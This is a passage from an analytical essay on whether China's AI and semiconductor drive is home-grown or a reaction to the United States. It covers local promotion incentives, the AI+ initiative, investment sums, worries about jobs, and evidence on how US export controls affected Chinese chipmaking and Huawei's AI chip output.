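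American military power had a similar effect. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School writes that the 1991 Gulf War shocked Chinese officers and convinced them that they were decades behind. In 2001, a US spy plane made a forced landing on Hainan Island, which revealed how much American forces could learn from Chinese signals. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed the reach of American surveillance. Bequelin thinks these episodes accelerated China's push for technological autonomy, including its BeiDou satellite navigation system. The chip guidelines came out a year after Snowden's disclosures, though the import bill would have been reason enough for them. Bequelin also finds the underlying idea in Kang Youwei, a reformer of the late Qing dynasty, when European powers and Japan were carving up China. Kang argued that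 Europe was strong because of its material power and that China should send students abroad to learn how to build it.

The foreign influence on China's AI plans was mostly technical progress abroad rather than pressure. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie by three to none in May 2017. The South China Morning Post calls Ke's defeat a partial trigger of China's 2017 AI plan, and quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee comparing AlphaGo to Sputnik and the plan to President Kennedy's moon speech. Ke's defeat can't have done much more than add urgency, because the State Council completed its long and detailed plan only six weeks later. Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible trigger for Chinese planning, since Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan two months after it (translated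 in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). But that plan carried out a 2015 State Council policy, which was made before AlphaGo had beaten any top player, and its stated purpose was to find new sources of economic growth.

American policy documents may also have influenced China's plan. The Obama administration issued three reports on AI in late 2016, including a national research strategy, and Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) places China's plan directly after them in a sequence of national moves. The Chinese drafters' remark about other countries' strategies is consistent with that sequence. The American strategy had noted that China was publishing more papers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Both governments were therefore following each other's work on AI before either had restricted anything to do with it.

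So the age of a policy does not show that China would have pursued it anyway, because a policy can be older than the chip controls and still be a response to the United States. The dates support only the narrower claim that American restraint today would not remove the lessons Chinese leaders drew from the Gulf War and Snowden's disclosures. For a strategist choosing what to do next, those old reactions count as part of China's own drive. They may also have made China more reactive, because leaders who already expect foreigners to cut them off will probably see each new restriction as confirmation.

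### An early test with supercomputers

In early 2015, the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology had built with Intel processors. The university planned to roughly triple its speed with newer Intel chips. The US government refused Intel a licence to supply them and, in February 2015, put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear weapons.

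In June 2016, a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place. It ran at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2, and used only Chinese-designed processors. TaihuLight would probably have existed even if Intel had received its licence, because designing a processor takes years and an earlier Sunway computer had already run on Chinese chips in 2011. Many people nonetheless concluded that the refusal had backfired.

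Tianhe-2 is better evidence of a reaction. Its builders replaced the Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of the calculating, with a Chinese design. They announced it within months of the listing, so they must already have been working on it, but they had planned to buy from Intel until the refusal. The upgraded machine reached about 61 petaflops in 2018, later and slower than they had intended. The refusal thus delayed the upgrade and led the builders to use a Chinese chip instead of an American one.

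It was a small and easy test for China, because a state laboratory that needs one machine can ignore cost and write its own software. An AI company needs many affordable chips that work with software its engineers already know.

### Speed, scale and aim

By the end of 2017, before the trade war and the first heavy US sanctions on Chinese technology companies, China had a chip fund, targets for replacing imports with domestic products, an AI plan and a private AI boom. None of these could have been a response to US restrictions aimed at AI, because there were none yet. This is good evidence that China would have pursued both AI and its own chips even if American policy had been friendlier.

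It is harder to say how fast China would have pursued advanced AI without US restrictions. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) finds stable exponential growth in both countries' AI publications. This suggests that research was growing on its own, although papers cost far less to produce than chip factories. The scale of the effort has changed a great deal since. In DigiChina's collection, Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan of 2021 mentioned AI only six times, far less often than the current one. Triolo, in the same collection, finds that the new plan focuses much more on security and bottlenecks than the old one, which Beijing drafted before the chip controls. But ChatGPT also appeared between the two plans, and the early record is not enough to separate its effect from that of the controls.

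Singer and Sheehan note that in 2017 Chinese leaders thought of AI mainly as a set of applications such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. They committed to leading in that technology before they had seen a general-purpose chatbot. Their plan is therefore strong evidence that they were determined to build an AI industry, but weak evidence for or against a race to AGI.

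## Economic and political reasons for AI investment inside China

China's leaders have reasons to invest in AI that would exist even without an American rival, and the most obvious is slow growth. The economy grew by about 6.5% a year in the late 2010s. Xinhua's *High-frequency data show improving trend in Chinese economy in October* (2026) puts growth at 4.3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.5% in the third, against a target of 4.5 to 5% for the year. Investment in property development fell by 20.6% in the first three quarters, according to Xinhua's *China's investment in real estate development down 20.6 pct* (2026). The property slump also hurts local governments, which used to earn much of their income by selling land and now badly need new industries. Singer and Sheehan report that after the pandemic many were so deep in debt that they could not pay salaries.

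Ageing is a slower problem. If fewer workers must support more pensioners, each worker has to produce more. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, lists demographic decline and slow growth among Beijing's reasons for spreading AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the founding text of the current AI+ policy, recommends AI for dangerous jobs, jobs that employers cannot fill, and elderly care. But China is also short of jobs for young people, whose unemployment rate exceeded 17% in 2025. Ageing is therefore a good reason to automate some kinds of work, but a weaker reason to automate everything soon.

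Chinese leaders also want new industries to replace property. The State Council expects the "intelligent economy" to become a major source of growth by 2030, and the products it wants developed include connected cars, robots and household devices. The plan has a precedent in Internet+, a mid-2010s policy that spread online services through older industries. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, notes that China's economy grew by more than 6% every year from 2015 until the pandemic, and thinks Beijing regards the method as proven.

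These motives stem from the Party's need to deliver prosperity, since it cannot point to an election victory. Chinese GDP per person rose 25-fold between 1980 and 2020 (Sheehan, *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*), and officials learned that people will put up with great disruption while they are getting richer. Xi Jinping has spoken strongly against a more generous welfare state, which he calls an "idleness-breeding trap", so the Party has to deliver prosperity mostly through growth and jobs.

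The timing of events makes it hard to separate China's economic and political motives from its rivalry with the United States. The American chip controls, the release of ChatGPT and street protests against the COVID lockdowns all came within about three months in late 2022, and China's growth fell to 3.1% that year. When Beijing began to favour AI companies again in 2023, it had both an economic reason and a competitive one, and either might have been enough.

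### How a slogan becomes spending

Beijing chooses which industries to prioritise, but provincial and city governments do most of the promoting. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford centre's summary of a study by three economists, covers 768,000 policy documents from 2000 to 2022. The central government issued 13% of them, provinces 45% and cities 39%. Cities were about twice as likely as the central government to offer subsidies.

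Local officials take up central priorities because their careers depend on it. The Party's Organization Department controls appointments and promotions at every level of government. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents and examined which officials were promoted. Until 2013 officials won promotion by pioneering new policies, but since then it has gone to those who most actively carry out policies from above. Local governments began adopting central initiatives at nearly three times the earlier rate, and copied the details more than twice as much. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, by Fang, Li and Lu, which the Stanford centre summarized, also finds a turning point in 2013. Luo and his colleagues follow policies only to 2020, but Chongqing's copy of the State Council's 90% target fits the pattern they found.

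An ambitious mayor then has to attract AI companies, and one way is to help pay their computing bills. In December 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, encouraged cities to issue vouchers for renting computing power. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* names Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chengdu among the cities that now issue them. The vouchers typically cover 30 to 60% of a company's costs. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million, and other cities have to consider whether to match it.

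Central government funding for AI also brings in money from local governments. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan requires provinces to contribute matching sums, and provinces that have done so need results to show for it. Government venture funds worked in a similar way after the 2017 plan. Private investors kept mostly to the coast, so the state funds brought AI money to inland regions that would otherwise have had little. State banks lend according to the same priorities. Once a policy supports an industry, its firms receive 6% more in subsidies on average and are 2.3 percentage points more likely to get long-term loans.

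Public bodies also buy AI. After 2017, the state installed AI surveillance systems on a large scale, which gave China's facial recognition companies a home market. More recently, the city of Xiamen published a list of over 100 possible uses of AI in its own offices. CSET, which translated the list, notes that the list includes contact details for each use, presumably so that companies can pitch their products.

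This usually leads too many places to pursue the same industries. Cities in the same province tend to choose similar ones, and SCCEI reports that cities that follow the early movers attract smaller and less productive firms. Solar panels are the standard example. The economist Lan Xiaohuan explains in Pekingnology's *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity* that local incentives make it easier to enter an industry, which can lead to excess capacity. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a research brief from Singapore, describes the same risk emerging in AI. In July 2025, Xi complained that officials everywhere were proposing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

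Some provinces specialize instead of copying their neighbours. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, has no leading AI developer but has specialized in data centres, helped by cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate. Yet even there the computing power is scattered. American Affairs puts the province's projected capacity for 2026 at the equivalent of roughly 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, spread across more than fifty data centres, an average of under a thousand each.

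### The rush to adopt DeepSeek

In 2025, local governments began adopting AI before Beijing had told them to. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. By early February, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had connected the model to its systems for over 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. On 18 February, the neighbouring district of Futian introduced 70 "AI employees". China Daily (2025) counted at least eight cities with DeepSeek in their public services by then, and reported that the Party secretary of Zhengzhou wanted every official in the city to master such models.

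TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports* (2025) reported that "China" had asked officials to use the chatbot, but the instructions it described came from leaders of several cities. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* found no announcement from the central government about whether it would also adopt the model. Local leaders seem to have guessed what would please their superiors, who were by then inviting AI entrepreneurs to high-level meetings.

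Adopting DeepSeek's R1 was an inexpensive way for officials to show enthusiasm, because anyone can download the model for free. A district could announce that it had adopted DeepSeek without building much or proving that its staff used it. The episode is good evidence that officials respond quickly to a fashion, but we can infer little from it about how much they would spend on one. They were responding to a Chinese success rather than a new American threat, although part of DeepSeek's prestige came from having matched an American company.

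### The AI+ initiative

The State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025 gave local officials more definite guidance. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets adoption targets of 70% for 2027 and 90% for 2030, and aims for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

The adoption targets in the Chinese policy are percentages for AI devices and agents, though the policy doesn't state what total they are a share of. The devices include AI-powered phones, computers and watches, so China could get some of the way to 90% just because people replace their old phones. Foreign accounts often make the targets sound larger. Singer's title describes AI reaching 90% of the economy, and American Affairs applies the percentages to the six fields.

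The ministries have since written plans for particular industries. A January 2026 plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for officials to choose 1,000 model enterprises and aims for 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) describes an October plan that would put AI development platforms in more than 20,000 software companies by 2028.

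Official reports of progress are hard to reconcile. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites the planning agency's figure of over 80% for AI's penetration of key industries, and counts more than 30 national bases where companies can test applications. But Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) cites the industry ministry's figure of just over 30% for the share of larger manufacturers using AI. Both could be true if the planning agency counts an industry once some of its firms use AI. The ministry gave its figure in December 2026, but Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives the same "more than 30%" for the end of 2025, so either adoption has slowed or officials are repeating last year's number. Shipments of smart devices, which are closer to what the target measures, exceeded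 100 million in the first half of 2026.

### How much money there is

The sums below are in yuan, each worth about 15 US cents in December 2026, unless marked otherwise.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 60 billion | Initial sum, before provincial contributions |
| Bank of China programme | 1 trillion | Five years from 2025, for AI and other technologies |
| Hangzhou computing vouchers | 10 billion | Four years |
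| Alibaba's AI and cloud plan | Over 380 billion | Three years from February 2025 |
| Alibaba's capital spending | 50.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Tencent's capital spending | 65.1 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Venture capital for AI start-ups | $4.7 billion | Second quarter of 2025 |
| MiniMax's Hong Kong share listing | $619 million | Early 2026 |

Adding these figures together would be misleading, because some are promises and others are money already spent, and a state bank's loan may pay for a company's data centre. Outside analysts' estimates differ widely. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of less than $40 billion in AI capital spending by China's major cloud companies in 2025, and a Bank of America estimate of as much as $98 billion for China as a whole. Bloomberg's forecast of no growth in 2026 now looks much too low, since Alibaba and Tencent together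 spent about $17 billion in a single quarter, though not all of it on AI.

Singer had predicted that AI+ would fall short for lack of capital. Start-ups raised $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest figure in a decade, and he argued that AI needs patient investors because a hospital, for example, may need years to adapt it for use. Venture investment may have recovered somewhat. Xinhua reported that capital investment in fields such as AI and humanoid robots in October 2026 was four times what it had been a year earlier, but did not give the amount. Most of the private money in the table, however, comes from two established companies. Alibaba also raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling new shares in August 2026, many times what MiniMax raised from its listing.

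Alibaba invests in AI mainly because it expects a return. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that the company's capital spending came to 118 billion yuan in the two quarters to September 2026, nearly a third of its original three-year plan. Part of the increase went to higher prices for chip components, not extra computing power. Sales of Alibaba's AI products have more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters running, with customers in cars, finance and biotechnology, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, thinks AI computing can earn back its cost within three years. However, the company's own models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion.

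American policy does not always provoke more of this investment, and may sometimes reduce it. The US government announced new chip controls on 16 November 2026. Three days later, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing power, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). He also cut his forecast of cloud growth for the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. The target in doubt is for 20 gigawatts of data centres, according to 王's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026). Wu may be using the controls as an excuse for the lower forecast, but if he means what he says, they are reducing Chinese AI investment in the short run by making it harder to carry out.

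### What would remain without the rivalry

Most of the AI+ programme would probably exist even if the United States were friendly or far behind. Factories would still want to save labour, cities would still compete for companies, and Alibaba would still have customers. American Affairs notes that the policy mentions neither America nor competition. Chinese leaders had already promoted AI+ at their economic conference in December 2024, so the policy probably did not originate as a response to the White House's AI plan, although it appeared soon after that plan was published in the summer of 2025.

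However, the emphasis on applications could itself be a reaction to the shortage of advanced chips. Luong leaves open whether China prefers cheap, widely used AI or has settled for it. American Affairs suggests the preference may well be sincere. The 2017 plan supports that view, since it was mostly about applications and predates the chip controls by years.

The rivalry with the United States shows more clearly in the conditions attached to the subsidies than in the subsidies themselves. Beijing's city government offers vouchers that refund 40% of the cost of Chinese-made computing power but only 30% of the cost of foreign computing power. The vouchers are a local response to a national growth policy, while the extra ten percentage points are part of the campaign for Chinese chips. That campaign began before the US export controls, but the controls have given planners in Beijing a much stronger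 reason to support it.

The rivalry with the United States is also a useful argument for people who want funding but cannot promise quick returns, and Gao Wen used it in People's Daily. A city that wants a smart-appliance factory needs that argument less because it can promise jobs and tax revenue. Outsiders seldom see officials' private funding applications, so estimates of how often officials mention the United States in them are largely guesswork.

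Promotion incentives make it harder to separate China's own drive to develop AI from its reaction to the United States. They would exist without any foreign rival, and they have encouraged investment in solar panels as readily as in AI. But they amplify whatever Beijing decides to pursue, including policies it adopts out of alarm at the United States. In Richardson's equation, they raise both g, the internal drive, and k, the reaction to a rival. They also make the effort slow to reverse. In October 2026, more than a year after Xi complained about duplication, the value of new contracts for computing and data infrastructure was still 45% higher than a year earlier. However, Beijing had not clearly asked for less, and in early November the State Council called for faster work on several kinds of infrastructure, including computing.

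### Worry about jobs

Fear of unemployment is a reason against investing in AI. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen people who advise Chinese regulators and companies to rank seven risks from AI. The effect on jobs ranked sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, almost level with misinformation. He calls these surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed over the same period.

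Several of Sheehan's contacts independently traced the change to robotaxis in Wuhan. In June 2024, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' "rice bowls". A couple of weeks later, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking and cancelling rides, though he could find no record of it. Such collective action would have worried the Party far more than a letter.

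The AI+ policy directed officials to assess AI's risk to employment, and a national standard later explained how to do so for generative AI but did not make it compulsory. An arbitrator in Beijing has ruled that a company may not dismiss workers simply because AI can do their jobs, since the company chose to adopt it. In October 2026, the State Council's general office issued guidelines with 18 tasks. They favour AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and call for careful control of its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). They also encourage companies to warn employees before introducing AI on a large scale.

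The same guidelines call for deeper implementation of AI+ to create new jobs. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that success would bring the disruption sooner, and that graduates could be among those who lose most. So far the measures apply to how employers use AI, not to the training of new models, so they could slow adoption in factories and offices without slowing a laboratory trying to build AGI. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to gain time, and he wonders whether companies would keep protecting jobs if competition became fiercer.

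## What US export controls did to China's chip industry

American policy had little to do with China's subsidies for AI in factories and city offices, but it has directly affected the country's chip industry. Since 2018, the US government has restricted what Chinese companies can buy, first one company at a time and then across the whole country. Critics say this strengthened the industry that Washington wanted to hold back. The controls did make Chinese leaders and companies more determined to be self-reliant, and they probably sped up the replacement of foreign technology in older kinds of chip. But they also left China with less computing power for AI than it would otherwise have had.

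### The measures and their official reasons

The US Commerce Department keeps a list, called the Entity List, of foreign organizations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. The department began by adding organizations to this list and later imposed broader controls.

| Date | Measure | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Seven-year ban on US sales to ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker (lifted that July) | ZTE broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea |
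| May 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List | National security and alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
| October 2019 | 28 organizations join the list, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek | Surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign factories that use US technology need a licence to make chips for Huawei | Huawei was getting round its listing |
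| December 2020 | SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, joins the list | Suspected links with the Chinese military |
| October 2022 | Licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and for Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips | Weapons development, military modernization and human rights abuses |
| October 2023 | Wider limits that cover chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Closing loopholes in the 2022 rules |
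| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools, with 140 new listings | Slowing China's production of advanced chips for military AI |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the next administration withdrew, and the listing of the AI developer Zhipu | Smuggling through other countries, and military use of AI |

The 2020 rule reached furthest. Huawei designed its own chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the best of them. Because TSMC's factories use American machines and software, Washington had a legal claim over those chips even if they never passed through the United States. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Washington also pressed its allies. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*,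 by Gregory Allen. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits.

The early measures punished particular companies for particular conduct. In October 2022, the US government restricted the whole of China's access to the computing power behind advanced AI, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls a decisive shift. The official reasons were still largely military, but a few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The 2022 controls are therefore an example of the lead-seeking that the spiral critique warns about, and enough time has passed to look for their effects.

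### How a ban can create customers

Companies that make chipmaking tools need a working factory to find out where their tools fail, and sales to pay for better versions. But a wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and an unproven tool at one step may ruin the work done at all the others. This helps explain why subsidized Chinese chipmakers kept importing their tools, which left Chinese toolmakers short of money and experience. Each chipmaker also had a reason to let others try Chinese tools first, because it would pay for the trial while its competitors shared the benefit.

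Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls broke this deadlock. Factories that might lose their foreign suppliers all had to look for local ones at the same time. The three argue that this coordinated Chinese buyers and suppliers in a way that decades of official pressure had not.

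Suppose a factory expects a profit of 100 with foreign machines and 80 with Chinese ones. If it buys foreign machines and Washington later cuts off spare parts and servicing, it will make only 40. Chinese machines are then the better choice if the factory puts the chance of a cut-off above one in three. If Chinese machines improve enough to raise the profit from 80 to 90, that threshold falls to one in six. So the factory may keep buying Chinese machines even if the chance of a cut-off halves.

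If this account is right, fear of future controls should have much the same effect as actual controls, and in one case it did. Yangtze Memory Technologies, one of China's most advanced chipmakers, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its production, although no significant US controls applied to it at the time. Allen cites a report that the work occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers.

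### The will to be self-reliant

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2018. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 already set targets for Chinese-made tools, including an EUV machine before 2030. Still, Allen finds strong evidence that the ZTE ban increased this desire. Xi Jinping and other leaders treated the ban as a turning point, and the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. A month after the ban, Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said it had made clear that China's advanced mobile payments were worth little without domestic chips and operating systems.

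In 2024, China's industry ministry reportedly told the country's telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Replacing working equipment is expensive, so the order is stronger evidence of the state's determination than speeches are, although a government worried about foreign spying might have given the same order without any export controls.

The growth of China's national chip fund is weaker evidence of the controls' effect than it looks. The second round opened in 2019, five months after the US put Huawei on its Entity List, and raised 204 billion yuan (nearly $29 billion). But in March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban, the press had already reported plans for a round of up to 200 billion yuan. The third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan. The controls of 2022 and 2023 probably explain part of the increase, but the industry had also grown and needed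 more capital.

Chinese executives who sell chips describe the controls differently from those who buy them. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said that US restrictions strengthened China's chip supply chain, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). After the December 2024 controls, several Chinese suppliers said they expected little effect on their business, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024). Huawei gains if US officials believe that controls backfire, and suppliers do not want to frighten their investors. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, which has to buy chips, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were his problem and that money never had been. These accounts could all be true, because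 a ban that deprives buyers of foreign chips also sends their business to local sellers.

### Chinese machines in Chinese factories

The share of China's chipmaking machines that Chinese companies supply is the most direct measure of how fast the industry is replacing foreign technology. Shivakumar and his CSIS colleagues put it at 10 to 15% before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip, it has reached 40%. For 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 controls, Allen gives two figures, 9.6% as calculated by CSIS and 15% as calculated by the research firm Bernstein. Shivakumar's and Allen's figures are calculated on different bases, but together they suggest that the share hardly moved in the first year and then rose quickly.

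Part of the rise in Chinese toolmakers' market share may come from a fall in purchases of foreign machines. Chinese factories bought foreign machines in bulk in 2023 and early 2024 because they expected tighter controls, and in July 2024 the heads of two Dutch equipment makers predicted that these customers would soon buy less. For example, if factories bought $35 billion of foreign machines and $5 billion of Chinese ones in one year, Chinese toolmakers would have 12.5% of the market. If the factories had full warehouses the next year and bought only $20 billion of foreign machines, the Chinese share would rise to 20% without any extra Chinese sales.

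Shivakumar and his colleagues note that the 35% share exceeds a Made in China 2025 target of 30%. In Allen's list of the targets, however, the 30% applies to machines for making chips of 14 to 20 nanometres, while the recent gains probably come mostly from machines for older kinds of chips. China missed its better-known target of making 70% of the chips it uses by 2025, reaching about 30%.

Allen also collected figures on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very fast from 2015, before any of the recent controls, and has grown somewhat more slowly since 2021. He suggests that the measures of 2018 to 2020 gave Chinese companies a motive to develop their own tools while American engineers and component makers could still help them, and that the controls of 2022 and 2023 then removed much of that help. His explanation fits the data, but so does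 the simpler one that growth rates tend to fall as companies get bigger. The figures omit Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, whose spending is not public and could be large.

China came to dominate solar panels, and its electric car makers became some of the world's most competitive, without American export controls to provoke them. Within the chip industry, Allen reads Bernstein's 2024 analysis as showing that China's progress in each segment depended on the complexity of the market and the technology, not on how strict the controls were. So China can localize an industry without an American threat. But solar panels are much easier to make than chips, and these cases don't show how fast Chinese toolmakers would have grown if their customers had never feared being cut off.

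### Comparing controlled with uncontrolled goods

Localization was already policy, so simply comparing China before and after the controls would attribute to them whatever Beijing would have done anyway. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by studying an older rule. In 2006, the US government proposed restricting exports to China of 77 types of product with military uses. After a review, it dropped 18 and restricted the other 59 from June 2007. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Both groups operated under the same Chinese industrial policy, so that policy cannot easily explain a difference between them.

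The affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 90% compared with the other group, and purchases from other countries did not make up the loss. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed 361% more patents in the relevant technologies, but they had filed so few before that the increase amounts to about one extra patent a year for every 14 suppliers.

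When the researchers matched similar firms one to one, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected firms' sales also fell by about 3%, so being more inventive did not make them more successful overall. The data end in 2013, and the 2007 rule required a licence only when the exporter knew, or should have known, that the product was for military use. That rule was much milder than barring a whole country from the best AI chips. The study is good evidence that controls can provoke innovation, but it cannot show whether Chinese engineers can replace an EUV machine.

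Research on the Entity List gives mixed results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that export restrictions through the list raised Chinese companies' research intensity by about 17% in the next year. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that after Washington added Chinese companies to the list, shares in their Chinese suppliers gained 3.5% and shares in their American suppliers lost 2.9%, so investors expected business to move from the American suppliers to the Chinese ones. But *Technological Decoupling?*, by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, finds that sanctions reduced the patent output of Chinese firms with American collaborators. A company might well spend more on research and get less out of it after losing its partners. Selection is also a problem, because Washington tends to list companies in strategic industries, which might have increased their research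 anyway.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examines the recent controls using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. It simultaneously compares controlled products with uncontrolled ones, exports to China with exports elsewhere, and the months before each measure with the months after. US chip exports to China fell by about 21%, although the estimate is only weakly significant. Exports of chipmaking machines to China from other countries rose by 66%. Those from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%, while Taiwan's fell.

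These findings count against the simplest version of the critics' argument. When Chinese chipmakers feared losing access to foreign machines, they first responded by buying more of them. Some of the extra machines may even have come from US companies. Allen's figures show that US toolmakers increasingly ship to China from plants abroad, and Bonnet and colleagues find that machine exports to China rose by 94% from Singapore, where two of the three largest US toolmakers have factories.

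If Beijing's new factories happened to need exactly the machines that Washington restricted, the method would wrongly count their purchases as an effect of the controls. A stricter version that allows for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products reduces the estimated increase from 66% to 37%.

### Huawei's and SMIC's chips

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Many people took it as proof that the controls had failed, because Washington had meant to keep SMIC from making chips this advanced. SMIC managed it without an EUV machine by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Lacking EUV has since become a bigger disadvantage. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million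 transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million.

Huawei's Ascend AI chips have relied heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), by the historian Chris Miller, reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC before the end of 2024. Sales of the 910C are therefore poor evidence that China has replaced foreign technology.

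The next model, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, and its design suggests that SMIC still has trouble with defects. The 910C contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. In the simplest model of chip production, the share of processors that work, or yield, is e^(−DA), where A is the processor's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure, since SMIC does not publish its own), 26% of the larger processors would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei probably accepted less silicon in each chip to get more working chips.

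Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, but that only 240,000 will have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so will use foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers.

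China might eventually make its own EUV machines. Scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built one with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines for chip production until after 2030.

### The gap in computing power

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia makes four times as many chips, and each has nearly seven times the rated performance. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, and Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. The US Commerce Department has underestimated Huawei before, expecting it to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI now thinks it made 800,000. But even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable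 to Huawei, its output would be only 6% of Nvidia's in 2026.

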